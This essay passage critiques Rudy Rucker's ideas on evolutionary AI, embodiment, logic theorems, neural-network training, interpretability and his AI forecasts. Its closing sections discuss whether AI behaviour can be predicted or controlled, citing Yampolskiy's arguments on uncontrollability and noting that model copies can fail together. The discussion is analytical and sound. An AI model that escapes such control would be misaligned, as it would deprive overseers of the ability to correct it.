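Rucker tried the method himself at Autodesk in a program called Artificial Life Lab, in which colonies of virtual ants evolved to get better at eating each other. In the 2026 interview, he says they "didn't evolve all that well". Evolution could adjust several behaviour settings, but he was never sure he had included enough of them. More fundamentally, he was unsure what kind of system he should be evolving: "Logic? Numbers? Maps? Links? Stories?" He also says that simulated evolution is too slow, because a computer has to imitate what a whole planet of creatures does in parallel, and that he didn't realize this at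 first.

Rucker had reached much of this verdict by 2005, when he noted that evolutionary programs often did no better than simpler search methods, and that years of faster computers hadn't made them much better at finding interesting things. He suspected the problem was the material they had to work with. In most such programs, evolution only adjusts a system that somebody has already written. DNA also adjusts an existing system, but the chemistry in that system already tends to form spots, branches and limbs. Nature's search might therefore be quite poor and still succeed because its material is so rich.

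This explains the ants better than the computer's slowness does. A faster computer would have found the best positions for Rucker's sliders sooner, but it wouldn't have added any new ones. John Walker was more hopeful about computing power. In *“The Roaring Twenties” Rudy & John Walker on LLM, ChatGPT, & AI* (2023), he told Rucker that evolutionary programs might need to reach a certain size before they "really take off", as neural networks had. In the same dialogue, Rucker says that irreducibility leaves no quick way to pick out the processes that could write a good novel. That difficulty makes evolution attractive, but it also means that evolution takes a lot of computation, because every candidate has to run before anyone can score it.

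### What a body adds

Simulated creatures also lack bodies. A real animal is in the world from the start, whereas a programmer has to supply every sense and movement of a simulated one. In 2005, Rucker thought this might be one reason artificial life had disappointed, and that artificial intelligence might struggle until it had robot bodies. He thought biology's computations were richer than those of digital machines, but he did not claim that biology "contains a non-computational element".

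Rucker has since gone further, saying in the 2023 dialogue that "we are not mere computing systems", because we have bodies embedded in the physical world. Asked in 2026 whether consciousness all happens in the brain, he answered "No, not entirely", and spoke of an "extra that we get from a physical body", a kind of buzz coming from the universe. He connects it with Hilbert space, the mathematical space physicists use to describe quantum states. His recent novel *Juicy Ghosts* has a similar premise, that a digital copy of a person needs a link to living flesh to be fully lifelike.

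Some of this is compatible with universal automatism. If everything is a computation, then so are the body and the world around it, and a lifebox on a company's server lacks most of the computation that a living person takes part in. Invoking Hilbert space doesn't commit Rucker to anything beyond computation either, since a computer can in principle calculate how a finite quantum system evolves, though perhaps exponentially more slowly than nature does.

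But if we are "not mere computing systems", then something about us is not computation, which contradicts universal automatism. Rucker offers no argument that this something exists. In 2023 he described a "persistent impression" that real life involves more than computation. He had already written in 2005, at the end of a long chapter describing the mind as a deterministic computation, that he still felt "something's missing, some breath of human life".

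## What follows for building and forecasting intelligent machines?

Neither hand-written logic nor Rucker's evolving ants led to machines that could hold a conversation. Large neural networks did, after training on huge amounts of text, and in the June 2026 interview Rucker says that mathematical logic explains why. His argument has four steps:

1. Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no logical rule can predict in advance everything that will happen.
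2. AI therefore has no "magic key", such as a logical system good enough to deduce intelligent behaviour.
3. People therefore have to let minds evolve or train themselves.
4. Nobody will ever understand in detail how the resulting minds work.

### Do the theorems rule out a magic key?

Gödel showed that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers undecided. Tarski showed that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines which statements in that language are true. Like Turing's theorem about halting, these results rule out any single method that covers every case.

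The early AI researchers wanted a program that reasons about as well as a person, and people can't settle every question about numbers or programs either. The theorems also apply to neural networks, which are programs too, so if they ruled out a mind built from logic, they would also rule out a trained one. Around 2018, in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Rudy Rucker*, Rucker gave a better reason, based on engineering rather than Gödel. He called the big logical systems "too kludgy, too unwieldy" and said they never worked very well.

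Turing's theorem also allows people to design a particular program and prove things about it. In his July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram studied tiny Turing machines that seem to add one to any number. One with three states works up to 6 but turns 7 into 9, and one with four states works up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. But seventeen machines with only two states are right for every number. They fall into three kinds, and Wolfram used software to generate proofs for each kind.

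He also describes a cellular automaton that doubles the length of any starting block of cells. Its patterns look complicated, and the time they take to settle varies irregularly. But a boundary on the right of the pattern never moves outwards, and the rule for the cells inside keeps it moving inwards until everything settles, so the automaton always doubles the block.

Wolfram calls such provable regularities "pockets of computational reducibility". He thinks a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything computationally significant. This goes too far if "correct" means only that the program follows its instructions. A programmer could prove that code applies Rule 30's table properly at every step without knowing what colour the trillionth cell of the centre column will be.

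A magic key might instead mean a short recipe for a mind, and there may well be one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI methods mostly harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Rucker himself sketched a "mind recipe" in *The Lifebox*, in which neural networks evolve through tests and competition in a simulated world. The recipe is deterministic, so the same starting number always produces the same mind. Rucker concluded that a mind equal to a human's "may in fact be rather concisely describable". Like Rule 30, such a mind would have a short description but require a very long computation. The defensible part of "no magic key" is that anyone who knew the recipe would still have to run it.

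### How training avoids the search

In Rucker's account of 2026, a language model has a couple of billion nodes and about a trillion adjustable connection strengths, or weights. The training program takes phrases from existing text, has the network guess the next word, and adjusts the weights after each guess. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. He credits John Walker with pointing out that a baby also learns by seeing what happens next. (In the interview he dates their joint blog post to December 2025, but it appeared on 7 December 2023.)

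The adjustments are more systematic than "guess and adjust" suggests. The network gives every possible next word a probability. If the actual next word had probability p, the error, called the loss, is −ln p. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. Training averages the loss over many words and nudges each weight w in the direction that reduces this average, L:

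new w = old w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A procedure called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights at once, using only a few times as much computation as making the guess. Simulated evolution has to test each altered program separately. Rucker explained backpropagation correctly in the interview with Voices in AI. But Rucker (2024), in *ChatGPT Writing. “Skinks in Rubber Flight.”*, attributed the weights to "a somewhat opaque process of simulated evolution", which misses this difference.

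The difference also matters for his remark in the 2023 dialogue about picking out programs that could write good novels. Training adjusts a network in small steps to reduce a measurable error, rather than choosing among finished programs, and it doesn't require predicting what the finished network will be able to do.

Rucker's point still applies to judging the result, because a model that guesses words with low error may not write a good novel. Walker showed this in the dialogue by varying the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. The model wrote bland advice about the meaning of life at zero and gibberish at the maximum of two. Rucker remarked, "Genius isn't just a matter of dialing up a single linear parameter." Somebody has to let a model write a novel and then read it to find out whether the model can write a good one.

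His 2026 account also leaves out a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses after the first stage were roughly the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

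Rucker attributes the success of next-word training to size. A few pool balls bounce around separately, he says, but a billion of them start to flow like water, and a large enough network goes through a similar "phase transition". Size clearly matters, since the network Walker wrote in 1987, with 42 neurons and 1,764 connections, could store about three letters of the alphabet before it started making errors. But Rucker offers no measurement to show that the change is sudden, and gradual improvement can look sudden on a test. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, improving its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the task from 11% to 60%.

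### Will nobody ever understand the details?

"Never," Rucker says in 2026. In the 2024 post he claimed that Gödel had proved it impossible, even in principle, to understand the weights.

Gödel's theorems do not show that questions about a neural network's next word are undecidable. A network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, so it always halts. In principle, you could answer any question about its next word by trying every possible input, but there are far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of a thousand words. Undecidable questions arise only if the network can run indefinitely with unlimited storage.

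Understanding a network might also be possible without trying every input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. This experiment confirmed their understanding of one detail of how the model works, but their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations were partial.

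Wolfram's view is closer to Rucker's. He expects training to almost never produce an "understandable mechanism", and he compares trained networks to trained wild animals, about which one can't be sure of anything. He bases this judgement on decades of experiments with simple programs, and it could prove right about most of what happens in a large network. The Dallas result shows only that "never" is wrong for some of the details.

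### Rucker's forecasts and what happened

In *The Lifebox*, Rucker guessed that machines would take until 2100 "at the very least" to catch up with the human mind, and he kept this guess in the 2016 edition. He estimated that a brain performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, which desktop computers might match around 2045 if their speed kept doubling every eighteen months. He expected the software to take longer because he estimated the computation needed to develop it by imagining a repeat of human evolution, with a million simulated brains running for a million years. Doing this in one year would require about 10^30 operations per second.

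Rucker conceded that a better method might bring intelligent robots "fairly soon after all", and suggested growing a brain-like network from simple rules like those that shape an embryo. Text turned out to be the shortcut because, as he says in 2026, the networks can play a game with language instead of evolving in a simulated world.

In a passage in the 2016 edition, Rucker came closer to what happened when he proposed giving up on logic and attacking the lifebox problem with "big data and fast hardware". But he imagined a search engine that would find and join relevant pieces of a person's writing, whereas he now insists that language models don't cut and paste.

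Around 2018 Rucker told Voices in AI that AI would probably come from neural networks, but he thought general intelligence would take another hundred years. In the same interview he called Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, "a good working definition" of AI. By June 2026 he considered the game "solved". He was right about the method, but at least by that definition his timeline was much too long. He had also said that an intelligent machine should ideally be able to write a novel.

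Rucker tested this himself on 17 January 2024. He gave ChatGPT about 500 words of a novel in progress and twice asked it to continue in the style of Rudy Rucker. In the passage, two people fly over San Francisco on creatures called skinks that have eaten a museum's Andy Warhol paintings. In one continuation, the characters return the paintings through a "temporal fold" and meet floating art curators called Aesthernauts. In the other, the skinks grow copies of the paintings on their scales. Rucker had expected "bland pap" and was "flabbergasted", though he found little humour in the results. He was most deflated that the two continuations were completely different and that the program could keep producing new ones all day.

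In the comments below the post, Rucker said he still went beyond ChatGPT because he wrote on several levels at once, also choosing words to advance the plot, make a joke or allude to his own life. He expected "ChatGPT version 20, say" to do all of that.

Looking back in 2026, Rucker calls the result "a damn good section" but "not good enough", and adds, "I'm still the king." By then, his evidence was almost two and a half years old. He doubts that current models could turn a writer's own life into convincing science fiction, as he does, but admits he hasn't tried them.

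### What can anyone foresee about an AI?

By Rucker's definitions, software is never strongly unpredictable, because a faster chip can always speed it up. A developer can therefore run a copy of an AI system in advance to see what it will do. This works even though language models make random choices. Walker found that every run at temperature zero gave the same answer, and at higher temperatures the copy can use the same random numbers as the original.

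But the copy also needs the same inputs, and nobody knows what a user will type next week or what a web page will contain. Developers can test only the situations they think of. Wolfram's machine that fails at 63 shows that a long run of successes can end without warning.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that no person can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person. He reasons that if you could predict all its decisions, you could make the same decisions yourself. You would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than anyone. The paper cites Wolfram, but this proof doesn't depend on computational irreducibility.

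The proof fails if the predictor can use a computer. Someone with a faster copy of the system could read its decisions in advance without becoming any smarter, just as you can copy a chess program's moves without understanding them. The argument is more plausible if it covers only what people can work out unaided. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win. To predict that a strong player will win, you need to know its goal and how good it is. This doesn't help with a fluttering leaf, which has no goal, and it doesn't tell you how the player will win. The rules of chess limit the possible methods,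 but he points out that in the wider world there are countless ways to reach a goal, and most have harmful side effects.

Averages can also be easier to predict than individual actions. Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But a steady trend can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss of thirteen OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Over the nine months after the change, the loss would have fallen by about 0.017 on the old trend, compared with about 0.117 on the new one.

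In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the forecast failed because the trend line contained no information about the company's research, not because of irreducibility.

Forecasters can at least check whether a trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models trained to reason. Unlike Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained automata, though, these curves aren't guaranteed to predict correctly.

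### Does Rucker see a danger?

Rucker is content with machines that nobody understands. "But that's not a bad thing!" he says in a 2026 interview. "It'll never be tidy. Get used to it." The big fear he mentions there is that President Trump might start a nuclear war.

He had considered the risk in *The Lifebox*, where he conceded that nobody could prove an evolved mind would never start behaving unreasonably. He didn't think this made robots especially dangerous, because we can't be sure of other people either: "Think of your relatives!" He called the writer Vernor Vinge's analysis of runaway machine intelligence "sober and scientific", but regarded the enthusiasm around it as another case of people predicting the end of the world. When Walker said in 2023 that artificial general intelligence "may be our final invention", Rucker didn't respond to the warning and talked about what human writers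 might still have that machines lack.

The comparison with relatives is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof that a machine will behave well, since nobody can prove that about a person either. But people have long experience of other people, and one unreasonable relative can do only limited harm. Thousands of copies of a model share the same weights, so they can all fail in the same way at once. However, developers can test a copy of a model in ways that nobody could test a relative.

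Yampolskiy also starts from unpredictability but concludes that AI can never be completely safe. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof in a discussion of whether people can control AI at all. His conclusion doesn't follow from unpredictable actions alone. Wolfram's doubling automaton is hard to follow in detail, yet it provably always produces the right result. A similar proof that a large language model will always stay within safe limits would answer Yampolskiy, but nobody has one.
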